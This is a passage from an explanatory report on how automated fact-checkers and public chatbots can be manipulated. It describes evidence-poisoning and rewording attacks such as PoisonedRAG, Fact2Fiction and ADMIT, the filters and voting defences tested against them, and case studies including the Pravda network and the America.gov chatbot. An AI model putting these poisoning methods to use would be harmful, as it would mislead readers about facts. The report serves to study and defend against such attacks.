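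Another method, CLEVER, uses one model that is given only the claim and another that gets the claim with its evidence, and subtracts the first model's scores from the second's. Suppose the second model gives a true claim containing "did not" a score of 2.5 for "refuted" and 1.5 for "supported", while the claim-only model gives 2 and 0. Subtraction leaves 0.5 and 1.5, so the verdict changes to "supported". CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy by about 10 points on adversarial claims, although it wasn't designed for them.

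It's unclear how much of this applies to large language models that were never trained on FEVER. Training on known attacks may also do little to stop new ones, which an attacker can develop using the retrained checker.

### Filtering suspicious documents

He and colleagues tested two defences against planted evidence, paraphrasing and clustering, on the agentic checkers DEFAME and InFact. With paraphrasing, the system checks a reworded version of the claim, so that planted documents no longer match its exact wording. Clustering, which they took from TrustRAG, sorts the results of each search into two groups by their embeddings and discards the denser group, because planted documents tend to resemble one another.

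The table shows the percentage of initially correct verdicts that each attack reversed. The attacker planted documents equal to 1% of each claim's evidence.

| Attack | Checker | No defence | Paraphrasing | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | DEFAME | 33.5 | 34.2 | 10.0 |
| Fact2Fiction | DEFAME | 42.4 | 39.4 | 26.0 |
| PoisonedRAG | InFact | 35.8 | 35.4 | 13.9 |
| Fact2Fiction | InFact | 46.0 | 39.4 | 26.6 |

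Paraphrasing made little difference, probably because embeddings reflect meaning more than exact wording. Clustering worked much better, especially against PoisonedRAG, whose documents all begin with the same claim. It cut the malicious share of the evidence DEFAME retrieved from 65.6% to 13.4% under PoisonedRAG, but only from 64.8% to 46.2% under Fact2Fiction, whose documents are less alike because they answer different sub-questions.

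Clustering helped less than the fall in reversed verdicts suggests. With clustering, the share of DEFAME's verdicts that Fact2Fiction reversed fell by 16.4 percentage points, but the share that were wrong in any way fell by only 8.6 points, from 55.8% to 47.2%. Many of the verdicts that were no longer reversed apparently became "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" instead.

A perplexity filter discards text that a language model finds hard to predict. It can catch gibberish, but attackers now use language models to write fluent text. In a study by He and colleagues, the scores of planted and honest documents largely overlapped. Wu and colleagues mixed 100 passages from their attack, ADMIT, with 900 honest ones for each of their datasets. The probability that the filter rated a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random honest one was 0.23, compared with 0.5 for guessing.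 A defender could reverse the filter and discard the most fluent passages, but this would remove good journalism too, and an attacker could easily make the planted text clumsier.

Both papers name cl100k_base as the source of their perplexity scores. But cl100k_base only splits text into tokens and can't assign probabilities, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

Wu and colleagues also tried FakeWatch, a fake-news detector, on 500 planted passages from each dataset, and it labelled nearly all of them as real news. A filter for unusual patterns of shared words also failed, because the planted passages overlapped with one another about as much as genuine ones did.

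### GLAD and the assumption behind it

In November 2026, Qazi and colleagues published GLAD, a filter built specifically for fact-checkers. It retrieves 20 sentences and keeps the 10 least suspicious, using the average of two scores. The first is based on how similar a sentence's embedding is to those of the other 19. For sentence $i$ with embedding $v_i$, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{coh}(i) = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

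and a low value counts as suspicious. The second score compares vocabulary. GLAD sorts the sentences into three clusters by the words they use, and penalises those that are far from the largest cluster or belong to a small one.

GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, compared with about 50% if half of the sentences were discarded at random. On the harder of two benchmarks, which has six possible verdicts, poisoning cut the verifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.271 to 0.140. GLAD raised it back to 0.236, compared with 0.201 for TrustRAG and 0.151 for another filter, RAGDefender. Without planted evidence, GLAD changed the score by at most 0.012, so a developer could leave it on.

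A filter can work much less well against a new kind of attack. RAGDefender removed only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences, although its developers had reported 94% against an earlier type of attack. In one test, the verifier did slightly worse with RAGDefender than with no defence.

Qazi and colleagues tested GLAD by poisoning only the evidence used to train the verifier, so they haven't shown that it protects a checker when someone plants documents about a claim being checked. Their attacker also knew nothing about GLAD, and they say the most pressing next step is to test it against an attacker who knows about it.

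GLAD also depends on most of the retrieved sentences being honest. Suppose 13 of 20 sentences (65%) are planted, which is about the malicious share of DEFAME's evidence under Fact2Fiction. If two sentences on the same side have a similarity of 0.8 and two on opposite sides 0.5, a planted sentence has an average similarity of 0.69 to the other sentences, and an honest one 0.59. The first score would then mark the honest sentences as suspicious, and a filter that used only this score would keep ten sentences, all planted.

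The clustering that He and colleagues tested relies on the opposite assumption, that the planted documents are the ones most like one another. Each assumption is reasonable for some attacks. But an attacker who knows which filter a checker uses can vary the planted documents to get past clustering, or make them agree to get past GLAD.

### Judging each document separately

Another approach is to have the model judge the claim once for each document, without seeing the others, and then take a vote. If document $j$ leads to the verdict $a_j$, the final verdict from $k$ documents is

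$$V = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a)$$

which is simply the verdict with the most votes. Isolation prevents one document from affecting how the model reads the rest, for instance by asserting that all other sources are out of date.

Suppose the checker retrieves five documents on the claim that New Zealand's Food Bill bans gardening, and decides by majority vote, with one vote per document. If every document that isn't false leads to "refuted", that verdict survives one false document by 4 votes to 1 and two by 3 to 2, but three false documents can overturn it.

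This guarantee holds only if every honest document leads to the correct verdict, but many retrieved pages don't settle the claim. For example, a system might retrieve two planted documents that support a false claim about the bill, one news report that refutes it, and two pages of gardening tips that don't mention the bill. "Supported" then gets two votes and "refuted" gets one, so two planted documents are enough to outvote the correct verdict, though "supported" ties with "not enough evidence".

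RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, also isolates passages before combining the results. Schlichtkrull (2025) explains in *Attacks by Content* that this isolation keeps planted passages from obscuring what the honest ones contain, but that the model may still prefer the planted answer.

Wu and colleagues tested ADMIT against three ways of combining evidence. In the first, each passage had one vote. In the second, the checker sorted the passages into three groups by similarity, and each group had one vote. In the third, the model wrote a passage from its own knowledge, grouped it with the retrieved ones, and chose the answer from the group it was most confident in. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that the attack reversed.

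| Dataset | No defence | Vote by passage | Vote by group | Most confident group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 63 | 93 | 54 | 33 |
| HealthVer | 59 | 78 | 43 | 47 |
| SciFact | 82 | 98 | 52 | 62 |
| Climate-FEVER | 67 | 87 | 48 | 43 |

Voting by passage made the attack more successful on every dataset. The figures without a defence match those for GPT-4o with five planted passages among ten, so about half of the votes were probably false. If even one genuine passage didn't settle the claim, the attacker would then have a majority. A model that reads all ten passages together can at least give more weight to the most convincing one.

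Voting by group probably helped because ADMIT's passages for a claim resemble one another. If they all fall into one group, five planted passages get only one vote. An attacker could weaken this defence by making the passages more varied. The third method did best on FEVER, where many of the facts were probably in the model's training data, but it would help less with events after the model's training.

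Fact2Fiction would often give malicious documents a majority in a vote among the retrieved documents. At a 1% poisoning rate, about 65% of the documents that DEFAME retrieved were malicious. If these were spread randomly across searches that return five documents each, they would form a majority in 76% of searches. For InFact, the malicious share was about 25%, which would give them a majority in 11% of searches. The real figures are probably higher for decisive sub-questions, because Fact2Fiction plants more documents for those.

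A vote might therefore help InFact more than DEFAME. It might also work better after clustering, which left slightly less than half of DEFAME's evidence malicious, but He and colleagues didn't test the combination.

### Why filters for hidden instructions aren't enough

Many defences for AI systems that read web pages look for hidden instructions. In *Attacks by Content*, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Schlichtkrull argues that such defences can't stop an attacker who simply lies. One example is a website that sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An instruction filter would not flag the page because it contains no instructions. If the promise is false, an AI agent that buys a ticket has still done what the attacker wanted.

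True and false statements can look the same in a document, so Schlichtkrull concludes that a system has to use information from outside it. The system should decide which statements are worth checking, search for other evidence, investigate the source, weigh the results and explain its decision. Automated fact-checkers already do most of this, but they usually don't investigate the source.

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues reported benchmark results that support the first part of this argument. They gave four checking methods three documents for each of 638 claims and replaced some documents with malicious ones. Some replacements contained an instruction to ignore the other evidence. Others were real articles in which a language model had altered a decisive detail, such as a date or a drug dose. The table shows the percentage of claims for which each method, using GPT-5.4, chose the correct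 label from six options.

| Method | No attack | One injected instruction | Three injected instructions | One altered article | Three altered articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (one judgement) | 50.2 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 38.7 | 18.2 |
| RAFTS (argues both sides) | 51.7 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| SAFE (splits the claim into facts) | 49.2 | 27.1 | 2.8 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| STEEL (assesses evidence in stages) | 53.9 | 52.5 | 42.8 | 32.9 | 6.3 |

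One injected instruction barely affected STEEL, but a single altered article cut its accuracy from 53.9% to 32.9%. Part of that drop comes from near misses such as "mostly true" instead of "true". On a measure that gives partial credit for these, STEEL's score still fell from 84.7 to 67.1.

More elaborate methods weren't generally safer. When one article was altered, RAFTS and SAFE did far worse than a single direct judgement. Splitting a claim into facts doesn't help if the evidence on the decisive fact is false, and arguing both sides may give the false article too much weight. These results are a reason for caution about *ToE* (2026), a newer checker that arranges evidence in a tree of arguments and sub-arguments. The paper presents this design as a path towards resisting planted content.

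### Does judging the source work?

Schlichtkrull tested 19 language models on 60 invented scenarios in areas such as finance, health and charity. In each scenario, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average, the models included about 88% of the documents. This fell to 39% when the model also received a sentence refuting the document, to 15% when it received a critical description of the source, and to 5% when it received both.

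The models responded to good advice, but Schlichtkrull supplied it, so the test doesn't show that a checker could find it on its own. All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The strong effect of source warnings could also be a weakness, since an attacker could plant false warnings about honest newspapers. A fairer test would include truthful documents, some with false warnings.

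Source checks also fail if the attacker can appear trustworthy. Schlichtkrull notes that fraudsters impersonate trusted organisations, or behave honestly until they have gained trust. The altered articles in Wang and colleagues' benchmark kept the style and apparent origin of the real ones. A checker could guard against such copies by fetching each article from the publisher's own address, but that wouldn't help if someone had broken into the publisher's site.

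Corroboration is useful only if the sources are independent. Five websites that repeat one press release provide one piece of evidence, but a checker that counts pages would treat it as five. Researchers could study this problem with a database released by Wang and colleagues, which links 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers. Counting publishers instead of pages would stop an attacker from outnumbering other sources by posting many pages on one website, although registering several websites is cheap.

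New events are harder still, because reliable sources may not exist yet. Schlichtkrull gives the example of fake disaster charities, since donations peak just after a disaster, before anyone has had time to investigate who is collecting the money. Almost every charity scam in the test succeeded when the models had no extra information. ADMIT exploited the same weakness in fact-checkers, almost always succeeding when there was no evidence for or against the claim.

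Schlichtkrull recommends checking claims that have circulated before against databases of published fact-checks. Researchers usually exclude these databases from tests because they make the task too easy, but a checker in real use has no reason to exclude them. This defence depends on recognising reworded claims, which may otherwise fail to match the earlier fact-check.

Schlichtkrull proposes fact-checking as a defence for other AI systems. If a fact-checker applies this defence to its own evidence, its search for information about a source can also return planted pages, which need checking in turn. The checker has to stop somewhere, perhaps at a list of sources that people have vetted. Such a list could exclude small or local outlets, and Schlichtkrull warns that biased judgements of credibility could systematically shut out marginalised groups.

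### Abstaining when the evidence conflicts

Developers can also reduce the damage by letting the checker abstain, usually with the verdict "not enough evidence". With five documents, they might let the checker give a definite verdict only if at least four agree. If every honest document leads to the correct verdict, an attacker then needs four false documents to reverse it, instead of three under a simple majority. But two are enough to block the correct verdict, and if all five documents must agree, one is enough.

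Abstaining therefore protects against false endorsements but makes it easier to remove a "refuted" label. The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. If the claim is that a medicine is safe, a false "supported" label could be dangerous, so abstaining is probably the better error. But abstaining on a well-known hoax removes its "refuted" label, which may be what the hoax's author wants.

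Models also need to detect when evidence is insufficient. Liu and colleagues describe a training method that uses examples with key details removed. It improved detection by up to 16.8 F1 points on a scale of 0 to 100, again in BERT and related models.

Wu and colleagues found that, under attack, some language models produced the verdict the attacker wanted, but with justifications that included doubts about the quality of the evidence. A fact-checker could be designed to abstain when a justification includes such doubts, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

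### Query limits, shorter justifications and human review

Limiting how often one user can submit versions of a claim would hinder attacks such as CAMOUFLAGE, which makes up to ten attempts on the target. It would do little against DECEIVE-AFC and ADMIT, which are refined on a substitute system, or against Fact2Fiction, which needs only one verdict and justification per claim. Attackers can also open several accounts, while a newsroom with one account might reach the limit through ordinary work. Ou and colleagues found that extra rounds of rewording brought diminishing returns, so a limit would have to be low to make much difference.

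Shorter justifications are a compromise between publishing the full explanation and hiding it. A checker could name its sources and quote the decisive passage without explaining how it weighed each point. Attackers would learn less about what the verdict depends on, but readers would have fewer chances to notice a mistake. The checker should probably keep the links to its sources even if it cuts everything else.

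Extra checks also cost money. In Wang and colleagues' tests with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAFE used about 8,400 tokens per correct verdict when there was no attack, compared with 2,000 for a single direct judgement. Judging five documents separately takes five calls to the model instead of one. Schlichtkrull notes that journalists often cite cost as a major reason for not adopting automated fact-checkers.

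Human review is the most expensive option. If a service checks 10,000 claims a day and sends 2% of them to reviewers who spend two hours on each, it needs 400 hours of work a day, or 50 full-time reviewers. Professional reviewers may also be harder to find on some platforms. Liu and colleagues point out that Meta has ended its partnerships with human fact-checkers.

A service would therefore have to choose carefully which claims to send to human reviewers. Good candidates are claims whose verdict changes when the checker paraphrases them, rests on a single publisher, or depends on documents that contradict one another. Reviewers may not recognise planted text by reading it, but they can telephone the ministry or hospital that a document quotes.

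An attacker could still overwhelm the reviewers by submitting hundreds of borderline claims, and a false rumour would keep spreading while it waited in the queue. The service could put widely shared claims first and show an "under review" label, but readers would not see a "refuted" verdict for the first few hours.

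## Manipulation of the chatbots people use to check facts

People who use AI to check a rumour usually ask a general chatbot or read the AI summary above their search results. Few use a research system like DEFAME. Chatbots and AI summaries work in much the same way as these research systems, so the attacks in the previous sections could in principle work on them too.

### Asking Grok, and other ways people check claims

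X users who doubt a post can reply to it and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true. Grok usually answers in public within seconds. According to the publication Indicator, "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it became part of X. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) initially reported 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A later version of the study puts the number at about 1.56 million.

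People still use Grok this way. *Fact-check?* draws on a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included a phrase such as "is this true". The sample contains 47,899 requests, which implies about 479,000 in two months, or 8,000 a day. A language model classed 24% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

X also has Community Notes, which users write and rate. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Of the questioned posts in the study's final sample, 3.3% had a visible note, so Grok was often the only one of the two systems to offer a check. X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post is accurate. When Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged the post true 51% of the time, so an attacker who wanted to discredit accurate reports would find many people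 already doubting them. But Grok's answers often have small audiences, according to an analysis of 169,137 posts that invoked it (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026, cited in *Fact-check?*).

AI systems now write some Community Notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one that searches the web and X, decides whether the evidence justifies a note, and writes it. Over three months it published 1,614 notes. Raters judged them more helpful than human notes on the same posts, and politically neutral raters scored them about 10 points higher out of 100. Only 13% became visible, compared with 18% of the human notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings.

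The ratings provide a safeguard that Grok's replies lack, because planted evidence that fooled the AI writer would also have to get past raters with different political views. But the raters judge helpfulness, and some may never open the sources.

About half of US adults used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. People also see AI summaries without choosing to ask a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Google showed a summary for 27 of 30 test questions and that users cannot turn the summaries off.

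### Four causes of a wrong answer

A chatbot may repeat a falsehood because someone planted it, because good sources on the subject are scarce, because the model made an ordinary mistake, or because the owner changed the system. Finding the cause takes evidence beyond the wrong answer itself.

In the notation used earlier, $f(C,K)$ is the answer to a claim $C$ given the available evidence $K$. Let $A$ be the planted pages in $K$, and $G$ some reliable pages on the subject that $K$ lacks. Planting made a difference if

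$$f(C, K \setminus A) \neq f(C, K)$$

so that removing the planted pages changes the answer. Scarcity made a difference if

$$f(C, K \cup G) \neq f(C, K)$$

so that adding the reliable pages changes it. Both can be true at once. Suppose a search on an invented scandal about a small-town mayor returns three pages, all planted, and the chatbot repeats the story. Without those pages, it would have found nothing. With a local newspaper's report that contradicted the story, it would have called the scandal false.

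In an ordinary error, the chatbot has enough good evidence but still gets the answer wrong, and it may answer differently when someone repeats the question. When the owner alters the chatbot, $f$ changes while the claim and the evidence stay the same. A routine model update also changes $f$, so a sudden change confined to one sensitive subject is more suspicious than a general one. The best evidence of an owner's change would be a record of the system's settings or a statement by the owner.

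Outsiders can rarely run these tests properly because they can't delete pages from a live search engine and often can't tell which pages a chatbot relied on. In the *Fact-check?* sample, only 30% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Researchers could save the pages the chatbot probably used and give them to the same model through the developer interface (API). But the API and the public bot can behave differently. Renault and colleagues found that API versions of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

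### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites with about 150 domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and were inconclusive in 18%.

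NewsGuard argues that the Pravda network publishes mainly to influence chatbots, not human readers. The network put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* counts just 207 false claims among them. Sadeghi and Blachez also cite John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence that somebody wants to influence chatbots this way, but it doesn't establish who runs Pravda or whether its articles changed any chatbot's answers.

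*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, disputed the audit in October 2025. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each question four times from each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, and the other 17 false answers had no visible connection to the network.

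The 5% and 33% are hard to compare. Only five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and three concerned falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked widely. The 416 answers also contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would, because they repeat the same few questions. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard published neither its full questions nor its scoring rules, chose obscure questions, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. The last objection seems weaker, since NewsGuard's breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims. NewsGuard defends its use of leading questions and questions written from a propagandist's point of view by saying that real users ask both.

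All 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to narrow questions about details the mainstream press hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because good sources are scarce, and that successful planting would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions.

This is a good argument against the idea that Pravda has shifted chatbots' views in general, but a weak one against planting. An attacker's pages should do best where nothing contradicts them, as ADMIT's passages did in the laboratory. Five of the 13 questions closely matched claims that appeared on Pravda-linked sites and were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. Scarcity explains why the pages reached the top of the results, but chatbots could cite them only because Pravda had published them. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that an attacker can create a data void, and Sadeghi (2025),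 in *AI and Data Voids*, describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information.

Propagandists may also benefit when a chatbot doesn't endorse their claim, if they only want it to seem disputed rather than false. In about a third of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without using it to support a falsehood, the chatbot presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports".

A case from Moldova is stronger evidence that planted stories end up in chatbots' answers. A fabricated news report, with AI-generated audio, claimed that the parliament's leader had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots repeated this as fact in a NewsGuard test and that several linked to Pravda sites. Those links make it likely that the Pravda network contributed, but they don't prove it, because the chatbots might have found the story elsewhere if Pravda had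 not carried it.

A chatbot that blocks Pravda's domains but uses Wikipedia could still pick up the network's claims there. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had been using the sites as sources.

Israel's government, like Russia's, has been linked to such an effort. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 unsigned reports in two days. A researcher found that an advertising firm had created the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The payments are better evidence of who was responsible than any chatbot's answers could be. The article doesn't report a test of whether the site changed those answers.

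### How chatbots handled propaganda in 2026

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots on 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China or Iran, or by actors aligned with them. They asked each chatbot a neutral question and a leading question about each falsehood, and collected 180 answers. In one leading question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots pointed out the mistake.

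On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about 75% of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so not all of the remaining 25% endorsed the falsehood. In one muddled answer, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

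Chatbots may have improved since the 2025 audit, but the two results aren't directly comparable because NPR used different falsehoods and left out the questions written from a propagandist's point of view. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of every claim. If those fact-checks were online, some chatbots may simply have found them.

The chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only when every relevant first-page result repeated the falsehood. AI summaries did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, which is a fair point about everyday accuracy, but these are the subjects propagandists care about.

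The test wasn't designed to find the cause of each failure, but Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or the harder questions may have had few good sources. Morgan Wack, a co-author of *Fact-check?*, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

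A government can also create that imbalance without targeting chatbots. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute the difference to state control of the media and found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom. Planting and scarcity are hard to separate here because the same government publishes one account and suppresses the others.

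### Mistakes that need no attacker

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing its own articles on them. It found 39 major errors in five months, which is a count rather than a failure rate. Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API and older models, so ordinary users of the newest versions may see fewer errors.

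Ordinary error explains many of these cases better than planted evidence does. Most involved images or videos, and the mistakes went in both directions. Grok labeled an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled real footage of a market fire from 2020 as AI-generated. It is unclear why a single attacker would want both errors. Grok also answered that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, although the correct information was widely available.

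Some errors persisted after Full Fact published a correction. For instance, two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine. A lack of sources can't fully explain this unless the search failed to find Full Fact's article. A record of the retrieved pages would show whether the search found it.

Inconsistency is another sign of ordinary error. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about the fighting. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported a falsehood in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when asked to look at the evidence again,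 which, if true, suggests that the evidence was probably available the first time.

Chatbots make ordinary mistakes often enough to hide manipulation. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which four chatbots made at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. A few wrong answers that help one candidate are therefore weak evidence of an attack.

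### The America.gov chatbot

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov, a website for federal information and services. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot's developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The chatbot based its answers on official sources and was soon contradicting the president. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale listed several of its corrections, including that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election with 306 electoral votes and that official data didn't support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment.

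The next day, Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, because it no longer answered such questions. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) covers both of Dale's reports. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) also found a change, but only on some subjects.

| Date | Question | Answer | Source |
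|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 29, morning | Have grocery prices come down sharply? | No, with official figures | Legum |
| Sept 29, afternoon | The same | Refused to answer | Legum |
| Sept 29, evening | Similar questions | Answered again | Legum |
| Sept 29 | Was there widespread fraud in the 2020 election? | No fraud that changed the outcome | The Straits Times |
| Sept 30 | The same | Refused to answer | The Straits Times |
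| Sept 30 | Did Trump inherit the worst inflation in history? | Refused to answer | Raw Story |
| Sept 30 | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No, with official figures | The Straits Times |

The most likely explanation is that the owner changed the chatbot. The official election results and price data did not change overnight, so neither planted evidence nor a scarcity of evidence fits. The chatbot also refused the election question in general terms, saying it doesn't provide political commentary or analysis of past elections, which sounds more like a new rule than a mistake.

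But the evidence doesn't prove that anyone acted to protect the president. The chatbot refused some questions on Tuesday afternoon and answered similar ones that evening, and reporters got different responses about inflation on the same day. Staff may have been adjusting a filter, the filter may have depended on the exact wording, or the chatbot may have been inconsistent. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site. Investigators would need the dated instructions and filter settings, and any messages explaining the changes, to find out what happened.

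The reported change mostly replaced correct answers with refusals, and none of these reports describes the chatbot starting to endorse the president's claims. Still, a refusal removes a correction, much as a "not enough evidence" verdict does. The change would count as a backdoor only if someone had planted it in the model itself. But from outside, a rule in the settings that blocks one topic could look just like a backdoor triggered by that topic.

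The Daily Beast reports that Elon Musk publicly announced several adjustments to Grok after it gave answers he disagreed with. It also reports that the AI tool on Truth Social, whose parent company is majority-owned by Trump, gave answers that contradicted him, so ownership alone isn't evidence of interference. Some changes are useful corrections. After NPR shared the questions Bing had failed with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Such updates make an audit hard to repeat, because the system that gave the wrong answer may no longer exist.

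### Why hidden attacks might go unreported

A limited search found no documented case of a hostile party using a backdoor or an optimised adversarial claim against a deployed fact-checker or a public chatbot. However, Bethany and Chiang showed that rewording can work on a commercial service, Perplexity.

The absence of reports is better evidence against large, crude campaigns than against small ones. Grok's replies are public, so thousands of oddly worded versions of one claim might well attract attention. If a single rewording worked, the result would look like any other bad answer. The post might also disappear. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts that users had asked Grok about in the *Fact-check?* sample were no longer available.

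Backdoors would be even harder to notice, because a 30-question test like NPR's would be very unlikely to include a rare trigger. Auditors also tend to choose falsehoods they already know about, which would help only if the attacker had chosen the same subject. Only the company could search its logs and training data.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the silence is worth. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that such an attack had already happened, and a 30% chance that the public would have heard about it if it had. Without any reports, the estimate should fall to

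$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15%. These numbers are only illustrative, but unless discovery is very likely, silence should change the estimate only a little.

Another reason to think these attacks are rare is that publishing false articles is cheap and needs no access to a model or its training data. A propagandist who can already get some chatbots to repeat a story that way has less reason to try anything more complicated, at least until chatbots get better at judging their sources.

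Researchers could look for claims reworded to fool Grok, because the questioned posts and Grok's answers are both public on X. They could group posts that make the same false claim and compare the verdicts on different wordings. If Grok rejected the plain versions but accepted a set of unusual ones from connected accounts, that would be much stronger evidence of manipulation than a wrong answer alone. A similar search for backdoors would need the companies' help.

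## Does a manipulated verdict make a falsehood more credible?

An attacker who gets a false claim labelled "supported" can quote the verdict as an endorsement. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) describes an attacker who promotes a fake story with the assurance that fact-checking guarantees its truth, so that the checker is "endorsing the attacker's fake news". This legitimation argument depends on five premises:

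1. An attacker can change the verdict on a claim that matters.
2. People see the verdict and trust it.
3. A wrong verdict changes what people believe or share.
4. Nobody corrects the verdict in time.
5. The result is worse than having no checker.

### Which verdicts matter, and who reads them

The first premise has good laboratory support, since Fact2Fiction reversed about 42% of DEFAME's correct verdicts. On the live web, planted pages have to outrank honest reporting. The premise is therefore fairly weak for claims about a presidential candidate's tax record, but much stronger for a rumour that appears the night before a local election.

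*Asking Grok* (2026) describes Grok on X as "widely adopted but shallowly used", and Grok's answers often reach few people. An attacker could reach more by posting a screenshot of the verdict. The experiments described below showed people the verdict directly, so they don't measure how much readers trust a verdict passed on by a stranger.

People also differ in how often they check information. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, let some participants click a button to see ChatGPT's assessment of each of 40 headlines. About half opened nearly all the assessments, 36.7 on average, while the rest opened an average of 7.5. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, similarly found that some chatbot users always checked the answers while others never did. A warm tone also made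 people agree more often with wrong answers.

A conversational style has a similar effect. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a supposed health assistant a question and receive a false answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives the example of an answer claiming that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and whether it came with a warning icon, a compulsory check, an optional check or none of these. People found the more conversational version more credible. The icon alone didn't reduce their trust, but clicking to verify the answer did. Nearly half of those offered the optional check used it.

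This experiment tested trust in false answers, but not trust in verdicts on claims that people had already seen. Every participant received misinformation, so the results show the effect of tone and verification, but not how much a false answer changes belief compared with a true one. The experiment also assumes that the verification tool is reliable. If an attacker has poisoned the evidence the tool uses, people who check an answer would be falsely reassured.

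### What a wrong verdict does to belief

Liu and colleagues cite research on warning labels to support the case for robust fact-checkers. Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants saw news posts either without labels or with warnings on a high proportion of the false ones. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) reports that the labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

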